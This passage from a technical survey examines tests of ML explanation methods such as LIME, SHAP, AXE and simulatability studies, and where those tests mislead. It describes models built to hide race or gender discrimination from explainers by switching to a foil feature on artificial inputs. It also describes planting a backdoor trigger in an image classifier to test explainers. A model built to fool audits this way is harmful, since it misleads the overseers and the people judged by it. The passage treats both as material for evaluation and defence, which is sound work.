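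To check whether binning alone could produce high scores, they binned the models' own outputs by each feature, without using any explanation. With fitted weights, these curves reached an R² of 0.781, against 0.805 for partial dependence and 0.823 for SHAP. They conclude that the explanations add information, but the margin is small, and LIME scored 0.762, lower than the binned outputs. An R² near 0.8 therefore isn't impressive on these datasets, because plotting the model's outputs against each feature in turn could give almost the same score.

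The software can distort such comparisons too. For regression models, the LIME library stores each set of coefficients twice, once with the signs reversed. Using the reversed copy, which looks like the obvious choice, makes a positive R² negative. Selbæk and Hammer found this during development and added a check using a model whose output they knew increased with one feature.

### Six metrics on damaged explanations

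Selbæk and Hammer also damaged the explanations on purpose to test which metrics could detect the damage. They added three levels of noise to the curves, or shuffled them, and counted how often each metric gave the intact explanation a better score than the damaged one, which would happen half of the time by chance.

| Metric | What it rewards | Least noise | Shuffled | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
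| Faithfulness correlation | Attributions that match the effect of replacing features by their averages | 0.940 | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| R² of the rebuilt predictions | Curves that add up to the model's outputs | 0.932 | 0.995 | 0.967 |
| Max-sensitivity | Attributions that barely change when the input changes slightly | 0.957 | 0.956 | 0.958 |
| Infidelity | Attributions that predict the effect of random changes to the input | 0.757 | 0.347 | 0.738 |
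| Sparseness | Attributions concentrated on a few features | 0.368 | 0.291 | 0.346 |
| Complexity | Attributions concentrated on a few features | 0.341 | 0.283 | 0.324 |

The paper's own metric didn't beat faithfulness correlation, and the small difference between them could be due to chance. The test arguably favoured the paper's metric, because it directly damaged the curves that the metric scores.

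The shuffled explanation scored better than the original on infidelity, the measure by Yeh and others, about two times in three. Selbæk and Hammer argue that infidelity mostly tests the sizes of the attributions, which shuffling preserves. This explains why infidelity might not detect the shuffling, but not why the shuffled explanation would score better. Part of the reason may be that infidelity multiplies each attribution by the change in the feature, which is right for a slope but not for a contribution. At x = −2 in the |x| example, the Shapley value is 0.8 and the slope is −1, so infidelity would penalise a correct Shapley value for having the opposite sign to the slope.

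Sparseness and complexity did worse than guessing at every level of damage. Noise tends to inflate the attributions of a few random features, and both metrics give better scores when attribution is concentrated in a few features. Neither is meant to measure faithfulness, but readers of a benchmark that lists them next to fidelity scores could think that better scores mean a more faithful explanation.

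Max-sensitivity's good result is less reassuring than it looks, because the metric compares explanations from the same method with each other and never with the model's outputs. It could detect the damage because noisy curves fluctuate, but a method that gave the same attributions to every input would get a perfect score.

### A trap in blending Shapley values

The binning step is somewhat clumsy, and a tester might want to avoid it by blending the explanations of nearby training inputs. For Shapley values, the prediction at a new input x would be

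prediction = average output + Σ wᵢSᵢ

where Sᵢ is the sum of the attributions at training input xᵢ. The weights wᵢ are larger for closer inputs (in proportion to one over the squared distance) and add up to 1.

This looks reasonable, but Selbæk and Hammer show that the attributions drop out. Shapley values always add up to the model's output minus its average output, so Sᵢ = f(xᵢ) − average output. Substituting this gives

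prediction = average output + Σ wᵢ(f(xᵢ) − average output) = Σ wᵢf(xᵢ)

The averages cancel because the weights sum to 1. This leaves nearest-neighbour regression on the model's outputs, which can be done without any explanation of the model. For example, if the real attributions at some input are 2 and 1, replacing them with −10 and 13 does not change the rebuilt prediction, because both pairs add up to 3.

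The blend also matches the model perfectly on the training inputs, because each one is at zero distance from itself and so gets all the weight. Its score drops on held-out inputs, which a tester could easily mistake for overfitting by SHAP.

Blending works for LIME because each of its explanations is a function with its own slopes. In the earlier |x| network example, the local formulas are −x, made at x = −1, and x, made at x = 2. A new input at x = 1 has a squared distance of 4 from the first point and 1 from the second, so the formulas get weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

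| What the tester blends | Prediction at x = 1 | Prediction if the second slope were 0 |
|---|---|---|
| LIME's formulas | 0.2 · (−1) + 0.8 · 1 = 0.6 | 0.2 · (−1) + 0.8 · 2 = 1.4 |
| Sums of Shapley values | 0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 2 = 1.8 | Not affected by any attribution |

The network outputs 1, so neither blend is accurate, but LIME's prediction changes when its explanation does. On the real datasets, blending LIME's formulas gave an R² of 0.463, below the 0.540 from its curves. A blend of Shapley sums might well have scored higher, but it would not have tested SHAP.

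### Nearest neighbours in the important features

A nearest-neighbour method can still test attributions if they determine which inputs count as near. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose such a test, called AXE, for models that make yes-or-no decisions:

1. For an input x, keep only the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs.
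2. Find the k real inputs closest to x on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's decision at x from its decisions on these neighbours.
4. Repeat this for every input, and report the share of decisions predicted correctly.

Their example has two features and four clusters of data, centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The model ignores x₂ and approves an input if x₁ is positive. If an explanation of the decision at (2, 2) ranks x₁ first, the neighbours it selects have x₁ near 2 and are all approved, so the prediction is right. If it ranks x₂ first, the neighbours come from both upper clusters, and the model rejects about half of them.

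Rawal and colleagues compare this with PGI (prediction gap on important features), which adds noise to the top-ranked features and measures how much the output changes. At (2, 2), mild noise never moves x₁ across the boundary at zero, so PGI is zero for both explanations. Stronger noise gives them different scores but also creates inputs unlike the real data. AXE never queries the model on artificial inputs, so behaviour that occurs only on such inputs can't affect the score.

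This protects AXE against a known way of disguising discrimination. An adversary builds a model that decides by race or gender on real data but switches to a harmless "foil" feature on the kind of artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates. These methods then report the foil as the most important feature. Rawal and colleagues tested ten such models on credit and criminal justice data, using explanations they wrote to rank either the protected feature or a foil first. AXE preferred the correct explanations for all ten models. PGI failed for three, and a related measure that adds noise to the unimportant features failed for seven. On the German credit data, for example, AXE scored the correct explanation 1.000 and the foil explanation 0.680 for a model designed to fool LIME.

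AXE ignores the signs of attributions, so reversing the sign of every attribution wouldn't change the score. The printed algorithm doesn't exclude x from its own neighbours. If the software doesn't either, then with k = 1 and no tied values, the nearest neighbour of x is x itself, and every explanation gets a perfect score. With k = 5, x would still supply one of the five votes on its own prediction.

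A more serious problem is that the explanation of x can reveal the decision that AXE uses it to predict. Suppose a model approves half of all inputs, and an explainer can choose from ten features that are independent of each other and irrelevant to the model. For each feature, the neighbours' majority has about an even chance of agreeing with the model's decision at x. The chance that at least one of the ten agrees is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9 percent. An explainer could always rank a feature that agrees first and get a nearly perfect score without naming any feature that the model uses. LIME and SHAP don't choose features this way, but a method tuned to do well on AXE might.

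### Models that make the same predictions

A sequel by Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, applies AXE to Rashomon sets, which are groups of models that perform about equally well and make similar predictions. Models in the same set may reach their decisions differently, and a bank choosing between them would want to know which ones rely on race or gender.

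The sequel criticises metrics that compare an explanation with a "ground truth", such as the coefficients of a linear model. Many of these metrics check only the signs and order of the attributions. They would give any explanation the same score for a model with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 as for one with 0.5 and 0.3, so they don't reward an explanation for showing that the first model relies more heavily on its first feature.

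AXE has a similar limit because it uses only the data, the attributions and the model's decisions on the data. If two models make identical decisions on every real input, any given explanation gets the same AXE score for both. Suppose one model uses race and the other uses a postcode that matches race exactly in the data. AXE would rate "race" and "postcode" equally good as explanations of either model. AXE can help with models whose decisions differ somewhat, but not with those that are hardest to tell apart. The sequel's experiment doesn't test this limit, because its table repeats the 2025 results on disguised models, all of which were known to use the protected feature on real data.

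### Training a student on the explanations

Another option is to train student models to imitate the model being explained, the teacher, and test whether the teacher's explanations help them. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) compares two students trained on examples of the teacher's outputs, only one of which also gets explanations during training. The explanations' score is how much more accurately that student predicts the teacher's outputs on new inputs. Neither student sees explanations at test time, so an explanation can't help by revealing the answer, as it can in AXE.

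The main teacher network classified film reviews as positive or negative. Each explanation highlighted the 10 percent of words with the highest attributions. Some students learned to focus their attention on the highlighted words, and others learned to predict the highlights as a second task. One control used random highlights. The other used "trivial" highlights, which marked the start of the review if the teacher's answer was positive and the next stretch of words if it was negative.

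For two of the students, the table gives the share of the teacher's answers that each predicted correctly. BERT is a network pretrained on large amounts of text, and the BiLSTM is an older, weaker design.

| Highlights in training | BERT student, focusing on highlights, 1,000 reviews | BiLSTM student, predicting highlights, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 71.1% |
| Random | 90.6% | 75.8% |
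| Trivial | 82.8% | 77.4% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 77.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 92.6% | 78.8% |
| Teacher's attention | 93.9% | 78.1% |

Trivial explanations harmed the BERT student but helped the BiLSTM student more than LIME did, although Pruthi and colleagues conclude that such explanations don't help. Even random highlights raised the BiLSTM student's accuracy by almost 5 points, so most of its gain apparently came from training on a second task. Random highlights are therefore a better baseline than no highlights, and against them LIME's gain shrinks from 6.0 points to 1.3.

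Different students also ranked the methods differently. Across all pairs of student types and training methods, the average rank correlation was 0.52, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Selbæk and Hammer's main objection is to this dependence on the student, since a stronger student may extract more from the same explanation or find patterns that the explanation didn't supply. They add up curves instead, which requires no student, but this is also a fixed way of reading an explanation and can't use interactions, as a student could. AXE instead uses a nearest-neighbour rule, which takes the explanation's ranking of the features and discards the sizes of their scores.

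A student may even benefit more from explanations that resemble its own workings. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, fed attributions from a translation network directly into the attention of a smaller one. Attributions based on the teacher's attention were among the most helpful. The attributions that a separate network could be trained to reproduce most accurately also helped the student most. A low score could mean that an explanation is wrong, or only that a network of this type has trouble using it. The student also had the attributions at test time, which Pruthi and colleagues warn against. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) likewise adds the explanations to the student's test inputs, so its scores may include the same kind of leakage.

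Language models can serve as the student without any training, but they can often do the task already. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict a classifier's answers, half of which were correct. Always giving the true label would score 0.5. With only a description of the task and the class names, the language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets, and explanations added little. Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" removed this shortcut, but the best "explanation" was then one that named the hidden class, which revealed nothing about how the classifier worked.

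*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared a language-model judge with trained students. The judge predicted how a model would answer a second question about a passage, with or without an explanation of the model's first answer. The judge and the students tended to rank the gains from explanations similarly for step-by-step reasoning, but their agreement was weak or negative for attributions. These correlations are rough because each rests on only three models and two accuracy measures. The judge's gains also weren't specific to the model being explained. Reasoning from Llama 3 raised the judge's exact-match score by 24.0 points when it predicted Llama 3's answers, but also by 18.2 points on average when it predicted the answers of two other models. Most of the benefit probably came from information about the passage, which would help predict any competent model's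 answers.

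## Checking the tests on models whose workings are known

An explanation of an unfamiliar network may score well because the test is flawed. One way to check is to run the test on a model whose correct explanation is already known. Dembinsky and colleagues list linear formulas, sums of separate effects, decision trees and small networks with hand-set weights among the models researchers have used for this.

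The tester has to know how the model itself computes its output, not just what pattern is in its training data. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) point out in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* that a model trained on data with a known pattern may predict well without using the intended features.

### Decision trees with exact explanations

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, argued that a fidelity metric should give a perfect score to an explanation known to be exact. They trained regression trees on 50,000 artificial images of circles, squares and crosses, and used 2,000 more for testing. Each split in such a tree tests the value of one pixel, so they explained each prediction by marking the pixels tested on the path from root to leaf. They ran the experiment once with black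 backgrounds and once with textured ones.

| Metric | What it measures | Perfect score | Black backgrounds | Textured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Correlation between the importance of the removed pixels and the change in output | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | The same, removing one region at a time | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | Average drop in output as regions disappear, most important first | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
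| Infidelity | Squared error in predicting the effect of changes to the input | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

No metric gave a perfect average, and infidelity ranged from 0 to 481 across the images with black backgrounds. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that the metrics aren't reliable enough for real use. They blame unrealistic inputs, because blacking out pixels barely changes a black background but leaves holes in a textured one. The two correlation scores support this, since they fell sharply even though the same procedure produced the explanations both times.

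The imperfect scores on black backgrounds are weaker evidence, because even an exact explanation can't always get a perfect score. For example, suppose a tree outputs 1 if a pixel's brightness is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the pixel's brightness is 1. Lowering the brightness by 0.2 doesn't change the output, but lowering it by 1 reduces the output by 1. Infidelity multiplies the attribution by the size of the change, so a perfect score would require the same attribution to be 0 for the first change and 1 for the second, which is impossible.

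Region perturbation scores have a similar ceiling. The labels and the trees' outputs in these experiments all lie between −0.92 and 0.92. If a tree outputs 0.5 for an image, its output would have to fall to −0.5 on average for a score of 1. A score of 0.22 may therefore be close to the best any explanation could get.

The explanations were also only partly exact. The path shows which pixels the tree used, but Miró-Nicolau and colleagues weighted those pixels by an impurity criterion computed from the training data at each question. Carmichael and Scheirer class this kind of weight as an inexact proxy for a feature's contribution, so some of the low scores could be correct measurements of bad weights.

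### Models built as sums

Carmichael and Scheirer avoid the problem of weights by using models that are sums of separate terms. They introduced this approach in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021) and extended it in 2023. The model is

F(x) = f₁(x_D₁) + f₂(x_D₂) + … + f_m(x_D_m)

where each term uses only the features in its own set D_j. The value of a term at x is its true contribution. For F(x) = x₁ + x₂x₃ at the input (1, 2, 3), x₁ contributes 1, while x₂ and x₃ jointly contribute 6.

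LIME and SHAP give x₂ and x₃ separate attributions, but the model has no separate effects to compare them with. The MatchEffects algorithm therefore links terms of the model and the explanation that share a feature, then compares the model's total with the explanation's total in each linked group. Attributions of 4 and 2 would match the model's total of 6, but so would 100 and −94.

The main experiment used 2,000 randomly generated formulas with 2 to 1,024 features and interactions of up to three features. Every explainer's error grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. LIME produced explanations for 39 percent of the formulas, compared with 80 percent for MAPLE and 91 percent for SHAP. It seemed to improve as features were added only because it failed to explain many of the harder formulas.

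Carmichael and Scheirer also trained neural networks with this additive structure on real data. The table gives the average cosine distance between the true contributions and those the explainer gives. This distance is 0 if the two lists of contributions have the same proportions, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that allows for dependent features.

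| Dataset | Partial dependence | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| Compas | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| Home credit | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
| Handwritten digits | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

The scoring adds to SHAP's large lead. SHAP measures each contribution relative to its average, so Carmichael and Scheirer add the average true contribution back before comparing. They don't correct LIME's values. Suppose the model is (10 + x₁) + x₂, both features average zero, and the input is (1, 1). The true contributions are 11 and 1, but SHAP and LIME both give 1 and 1. The correction turns SHAP's values into 11 and 1, a perfect match, while LIME's cosine distance is 0.23. With SHAP's correction, an explainer that always returned zero would have a distance of only 0.004.

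The errors can still matter to users. One feature in the Boston data is derived from the proportion of Black residents in each town. MAPLE missed this feature's effect on the network's predictions altogether, and LIME recovered only the average effect. SHAP came close to the true curve.

An explainer's contributions should add up to the model's output, so their sum can be used to predict it. Carmichael and Scheirer ranked explainers by how accurately they predicted the output and by how correct their contributions were. Across seven models, including some that weren't networks, the correlation between the two rankings varied from 0.20 to 1.00. Each correlation is based on only four or five explainers, but the low ones suggest that held-out and interpolation tests, which score only the predictions, may not show which explainers' contributions are most correct.

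### Planting a feature in an image network

He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, began by testing two explanation methods on a network that detects security flaws in program code. When they deleted the 20 percent of words that a method marked as most important, the network's confidence fell by about 72 percentage points for each method. It fell more, by 88 points, when they deleted random words.

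On photographs, too, deleting randomly chosen pixels lowered the network's confidence more than deleting the pixels chosen by most explanation methods, a result called random dominance. This probably happens because deletion creates inputs unlike the training data. In a set of small photographs, a detector flagged 10 percent of the original test images as unusual but 64 percent of those with deleted pixels.

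Their alternative is to plant a feature that the network is known to use. One of their three tests, the evolving-model-with-backdoor test, works as follows:

1. Start with a trained image classifier and choose a trigger, such as a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the lower right corner.
2. Continue training with the square added to some images, always labelled as one target class. In the experiments these made up 5 percent of the training data. Save a copy of the network at regular intervals.
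3. Give each copy the same image with the square on it, and record the probability of the target class. This rises as the network learns the shortcut.
4. Run the explainer on each copy, take the top 10 percent of pixels, and record how much of the square they cover.
5. Compute the correlation between the probabilities and the coverage.

In one example, the correlation was 0.979 for the saliency map (also called Vanilla Gradients) and 0.607 for LIME. A method that did not depend on the network would mark the same pixels every time, so its coverage would not rise with the probability.

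The second test keeps the network fixed and adds the square to an image bit by bit. This resembles an interpolation test, but a method that only marked bright pixels could pass it, because there would be more of the square to mark at each step. In He and colleagues' example for this test, the saliency map's correlation was −0.880. So an explainer can do very well on one trend test and very badly on another, which is presumably why they average all three.

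The third test checks whether explanations change most during the parts of training when the network's loss changes most. It needs no trigger, so testers can run it on an ordinary network if they have saved copies from training. However, it doesn't show whether any particular explanation is right.

Correlation also doesn't depend on the overall level of coverage. If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9 while the share of the square that the explainer marks rises only from 1 to 3 to 5 percent, the correlation is still 1.

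He and colleagues checked their tests on a network that had learned to tell aeroplanes from cats largely by the background. The network was right 90 percent of the time when shown only the background, but 58 percent of the time when shown only the object. The trend tests compared two gradient-based methods and ranked higher the one whose explanations matched the background more closely, with a similarity of 0.81 against 0.25 for the other. This is encouraging, but a random choice between two methods would also be right half the time.

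### How far the results carry over

Models whose workings are known are usually simpler than the networks that people want explained. Carmichael and Scheirer argue that this makes failures informative, because an explainer that fails on a simple model shouldn't be expected to succeed on a complicated one. In their own results, though, the explainers generally did worse on sums of smooth curves than on the additive neural networks, which complicates the argument. On the home credit data, LIME's error was 0.949 for the curves and 0.193 for the network. Success on a known model is an even less reliable guide to performance on other models, and they acknowledge in the 2021 version that the framework can identify poor explainers but can't prove that one is faithful for all models.

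The additive framework is also a weaker test on an ordinary network, where most features may interact. MatchEffects would then put all of them in one group, and any attributions that added up to the right total would pass. To detect this, Carmichael and Scheirer report a second score that measures how well the explanation's terms overlap with the model's. If all of a model's 100 features interact and the explainer treats each one separately, this score is 0.01, compared with 1 for a perfect match.

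Another difference, noted by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, is that a tree's explanation is a few pixels scattered across the image, while image networks respond to local patterns and usually produce compact highlighted areas. A metric that removes whole regions may work better on compact areas. The exact numbers from the tree experiment are therefore a poor guide to how the metrics perform on image networks, although the sensitivity to blacked-out pixels probably applies to them too.

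Networks with hand-set weights are a closer match. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) built 14 networks that each detect a particular group of atoms in a molecule, and found no classification errors on millions of molecules. They gave each network two alternative output formulas that produced the same classifications. Integrated Gradients ranked the relevant atoms above all others in every test molecule for 11 of the 14 networks with one formula, but for only one network with the other.

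Matuszek and colleagues also made two versions of one network that give identical outputs on real molecules. Integrated Gradients was perfect on the first version but spread its attributions to irrelevant atoms on the second. This method uses the network's slopes on partly faded copies of the molecule, so the two versions must behave differently on or near those copies. Testing on held-out molecules can't detect the difference, but testing on blends of molecules with a blank input might. They caution that their networks show such failures can occur but don't show how common they are in trained networks.

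### Current evaluations of tabular explanations

These checks have not become routine. The 2026 study *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* applied five metrics to LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation, using logistic regressions, random forests and boosted trees on 32 datasets. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and uses the change in output as that feature's attribution.

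One of the metrics was the faithfulness estimate, on which the exact tree explanations had scored 0.78 and 0.49. Feature ablation averaged 0.79 to 0.99 across groups of models and predictions, compared with 0.21 to 0.57 for Kernel SHAP and −0.10 to 0.50 for LIME. The study suggests that feature ablation scored so well because the metric, like feature ablation, replaces features and measures the change.

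A metric that removes one feature at a time can give a perfect score to misleading attributions. Let the model be f(x) = max(x₁, x₂) + 0.1x₃, where all three features equal 1 and removing a feature sets it to 0. Removing either x₁ or x₂ alone doesn't change the output, because the other is still 1. Feature ablation therefore gives attributions of 0, 0 and 0.1. The metric is based on the same three changes, so the correlation is perfect, although x₁ and x₂ together account for 1 of the output of 1.1.

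The selectivity metric, which removes features cumulatively, barely separated the methods, whose averages differed by at most 0.04 within any group. Without a known correct explanation, we can't tell whether the methods are equally good or the metric fails to distinguish them. The study's logistic regressions could have helped, since their coefficients give the true contributions to the log-odds.

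Comparing explanations with random attributions is an easier safeguard, and some recent work includes it. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), the rank correlations for SHAP and LIME were between 0.6 and 0.75 on California house prices and about 0.3 on wine quality, while random attributions scored about zero. The SHAP and LIME explanations therefore contain some information about the models, but scoring above random doesn't mean they are correct.

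### What a prediction test should show first

Before relying on a held-out or interpolation test, a tester could try it on models whose workings are known, using both correct and incorrect explanations. Correct explanations are the easier case, because an explanation that gives the model's exact formula will predict the model's output on every input and so pass the test.

The incorrect explanations take more thought to choose, because random ones are too easy to reject. Selbæk and Hammer's trial of six metrics used explanations damaged by different amounts, which also shows how small an error a test can detect. A trial should also include explanations that are wrong but predict well, such as one that names the wrong feature out of two that always match in the real data. Neither held-out inputs nor blends of real inputs can expose that mistake.

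Such a trial gives the test's error rates. Suppose the test passes 95 percent of correct explanations and 20 percent of incorrect ones. If half of an explainer's explanations are correct, then 83 percent of those that pass will be correct. If only one in ten is correct, then 35 percent of those that pass will be. A pass therefore deserves much less trust when the explainer is usually wrong.

These rates apply only to networks similar to the known models. An explainer's errors can grow with the number of features and interactions, so a trial on formulas with five features can't show that a test is reliable on a network with 500. The trial should vary the number of features, the number of interactions, and the correlations between features, and it should include trained networks with planted triggers. If the share of incorrect explanations that pass rises steadily with the number of interactions,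 the tester has no good reason to assume that it stops rising beyond the largest model in the trial.

Shanklin and colleagues add that a reliable metric may still measure the wrong thing. A rejected loan applicant may want to know which features the decision depended on, while a held-out test measures how well the explanation predicts decisions about other people. Low error rates on known models help that applicant only if the tester judged explanations by whether they named the right features, not just by whether they predicted the right outputs.

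## Whether matching outputs show matching reasons

People who trust a held-out test usually rely on an argument like this:

1. A faithful explanation predicts the network's outputs on new inputs.
2. This explanation predicts the network's outputs on new inputs.
3. An unfaithful explanation would probably fail to do so.
4. Therefore, this explanation is probably faithful.

The first two statements don't support the conclusion by themselves. Measles causes fever, but most people with a fever don't have measles. The argument also depends on how often unfaithful explanations pass the test. If they pass as often as faithful ones, passing is no evidence of faithfulness, however high the score.

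Developers of explainers sometimes openly infer reasons from matching outputs. *BELLA* (2023), which introduces a local linear explainer, concedes that a black box might have rolled a die to produce its output. But it argues that if several similar inputs get similar outputs, we can use "abductive reasoning" (inferring whatever would best explain the evidence) to conclude that their shared features may have contributed.

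Successful predictions can be strong evidence for a theory. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, give the example of an orchid that Charles Darwin examined in 1862, which had nectar at the end of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long. Darwin predicted that Madagascar must have a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it, and the moth was found more than four decades later. Few wrong theories would have predicted such an unlikely animal. A surrogate's success is weaker evidence, because the explainer chose the surrogate for its match to thousands of the network's outputs. It will usually match more outputs of the same kind, whether or not it uses the right features. Biderman and colleagues make a similar point about training, where researchers could fit a curve to past runs and predict the result of the next one without understanding what drives it.

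### Faithful explanations that predict badly

An explanation can give the right reason for one prediction and still predict the network's outputs badly elsewhere. Koriche and colleagues show this using two kinds of error. In their framework, each feature is +1 or −1, and the network's output f lies between −1 and 1. An explanation is a linear formula g with few features that matches the network exactly at the input x0.

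relevance error = E[¼(f(z) − f(x0))²], over inputs z with g(z) = g(x0)

fidelity error = E[¼(g(z) − f(z))²], over all inputs z in the neighbourhood

Suppose that a network approves a loan (+1) if the applicant has a high income, a guarantor or a large deposit, and rejects it (−1) otherwise. The applicant x0 has a high income but no guarantor and no large deposit. If all eight combinations of the three features are equally likely, two possible explanations compare as follows:

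| Explanation | Relevance error | Fidelity error |
|---|---|---|
| Income decides: g is 1 for a high income and −1 otherwise | 0 | 0.375 |
| No feature matters: g is always 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The network approves everyone with a high income, so the first explanation gives a correct reason for this approval. But it predicts rejection for all four combinations without a high income, and the network approves three of them. The second explanation gives no reason, yet its fidelity error is a third as large.

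Koriche and colleagues account for this by splitting the fidelity error in two. Let A be the set of inputs to which the formula gives the same value as x0. Then

fidelity error = P(A) · relevance error + P(not A) · average error outside A

A low relevance error puts no limit on the error outside A. In the other direction there is a guarantee, because the relevance error can't exceed the fidelity error divided by P(A). For the neighbourhoods that Koriche and colleagues use, this means

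relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k · fidelity error

where k is the number of features in the formula. A larger σ here means a smaller neighbourhood, the reverse of LIME's kernel width. With five features, the multiplier is 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.3 at σ = 3. A tester who insists on high fidelity will therefore accept only relevant explanations but will also reject some good ones.

One reply is that the tester scored the income explanation on cases it was not meant to cover. "Approved because of a high income" is a claim about people with high incomes, so the tester should check it on them. Koriche and colleagues describe an existing method, ANCHORS, that works this way. It produces a rule and estimates its precision, the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same decision as x0. The income rule has a precision of 1, but so does a rule that lists every feature of x0, so the tester also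 has to limit the rule's length. With these changes, it seems reasonable to accept that a faithful explanation predicts the network's decisions on the inputs it covers.

### What a high score can leave out

The next step in the argument is that this explanation predicts the network. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that no simple explanation can do so perfectly, since a perfect one could replace the network. Rudin argues that users can't trust an explanation that agrees with the network 90 percent of the time, because it is wrong the other 10 percent. This seems too strict, since a tester can query the network to find where the errors occur, although it still matters what the explanation misses.

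Eshbaugh's insurance example shows that a surrogate can closely match a network's outputs and still miss an important part of what the network learned. The linear surrogate captured all but 8 percent of the variance in the network's outputs. However, the network's R² on actual costs was only 0.09 higher than an ordinary linear model's, so the missing 8 percent could contain most of what the network had learned beyond a linear relationship. A linear surrogate can't represent any of that, so its high score doesn't help explain why the network is the better model.

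The surrogate predicts actual costs less accurately than the ordinary linear model (an R² of 0.67, against 0.78), but part of this shortfall probably comes from how Eshbaugh fitted the surrogate or from differences between the training and test data. If both formulas were the best linear fits on the same data, the difference between them would be the linear part of the network's own error and would account for 0.78 − 0.67 = 0.11 of the variance in costs. Subtracting this linear part from the network's output would then raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98, and it is implausible that so simple a correction could help that much.

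The California results support the broader point without this complication. The surrogate's typical error on house prices was 38 percent higher than the network's in the middle 80 percent of areas by income, but 9 percent lower in the richest tenth. The surrogate's fidelity was almost the same in both groups, so a user couldn't have used a fidelity score to decide which model to rely on for prices.

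A surrogate with a high score can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem guarantees that an overly simple surrogate fails on some inputs, but not that those inputs are important. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found failures on inputs that the network itself handled well.

Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. The strings used 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. A transformer determines which earlier symbols to draw on by comparing lists of numbers, a mechanism called attention. The researchers simplified these lists by keeping only the few directions in which they varied most across 1,000 training sequences, and left the rest of the network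 unchanged.

The simplified network, with only four directions left, matched the original's predictions almost 100 percent of the time on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training. On strings with new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often made different predictions. Anyone who studied only the simplified version would have concluded that the original couldn't handle new patterns.

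Another simplification erred in the opposite direction, making the original network look more accurate than it was. It forced the network to put all its attention on the single highest-scoring symbol. The simplified network matched the original well even on new patterns, but it was slightly more accurate than the original on strings nested more deeply than any in training. An explanation can therefore pass a test on one kind of unfamiliar input and fail on another.

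Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in somewhat larger networks trained to complete Java code. They simplified one attention component at a time. For one component, the simplified and original networks agreed on 75 percent of repeated words in Java but on as few as 61 percent in languages absent from training. Simplification had no visible extra effect on Java code with deeper nesting, so the problem doesn't arise with every change of inputs. One possible cause is that a feature can vary little in the training data but matter a great deal elsewhere. Large language models may behave differently. The simplified networks kept most of the original's weights. A surrogate fitted only to outputs has even less in common with the original, so it seems unlikely to do better on unfamiliar inputs.

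### Two features that always match

The argument also depends on unfaithful explanations failing the test. If two features always match in the data, the test may be unable to catch an explanation that cites the wrong one.

Suppose that a network sets the power of a unit that heats and cools a room. Its inputs are the readings of two thermometers, A and B, in degrees above or below the target temperature. In all the records, the two readings are equal. The network uses only thermometer A, and the surrogate uses only thermometer B:

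f(a, b) = |a|

g(a, b) = |b|

| Test input | A | B | Network | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real input used for fitting | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| A held-out real input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A blend of 25% of the first and 75% of the second | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Thermometer A broken and stuck at zero | 0 | −3 | 0 | 3 |

The surrogate matches the network on every held-out input, because the two readings are equal there. It also matches on every interpolated input. If the blended inputs have readings (a₁, b₁), (a₂, b₂) and so on, with weights α₁, α₂ and so on, the blend has the readings

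a = α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + …

b = α₁b₁ + α₂b₂ + …

Each aᵢ equals bᵢ, so a equals b. The surrogate gets an R² of 1 on both tests, however many inputs the tester uses. But it gives the building's staff the wrong answer about which thermometer controls the power. The last row of the table shows the mistake with a single query. The room is three degrees too cold, but the network turns the unit off because thermometer A reads zero.

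The surrogate is one of infinitely many formulas that fit the records perfectly. Any number c gives another:

g_c(a, b) = |c·a + (1 − c)·b|

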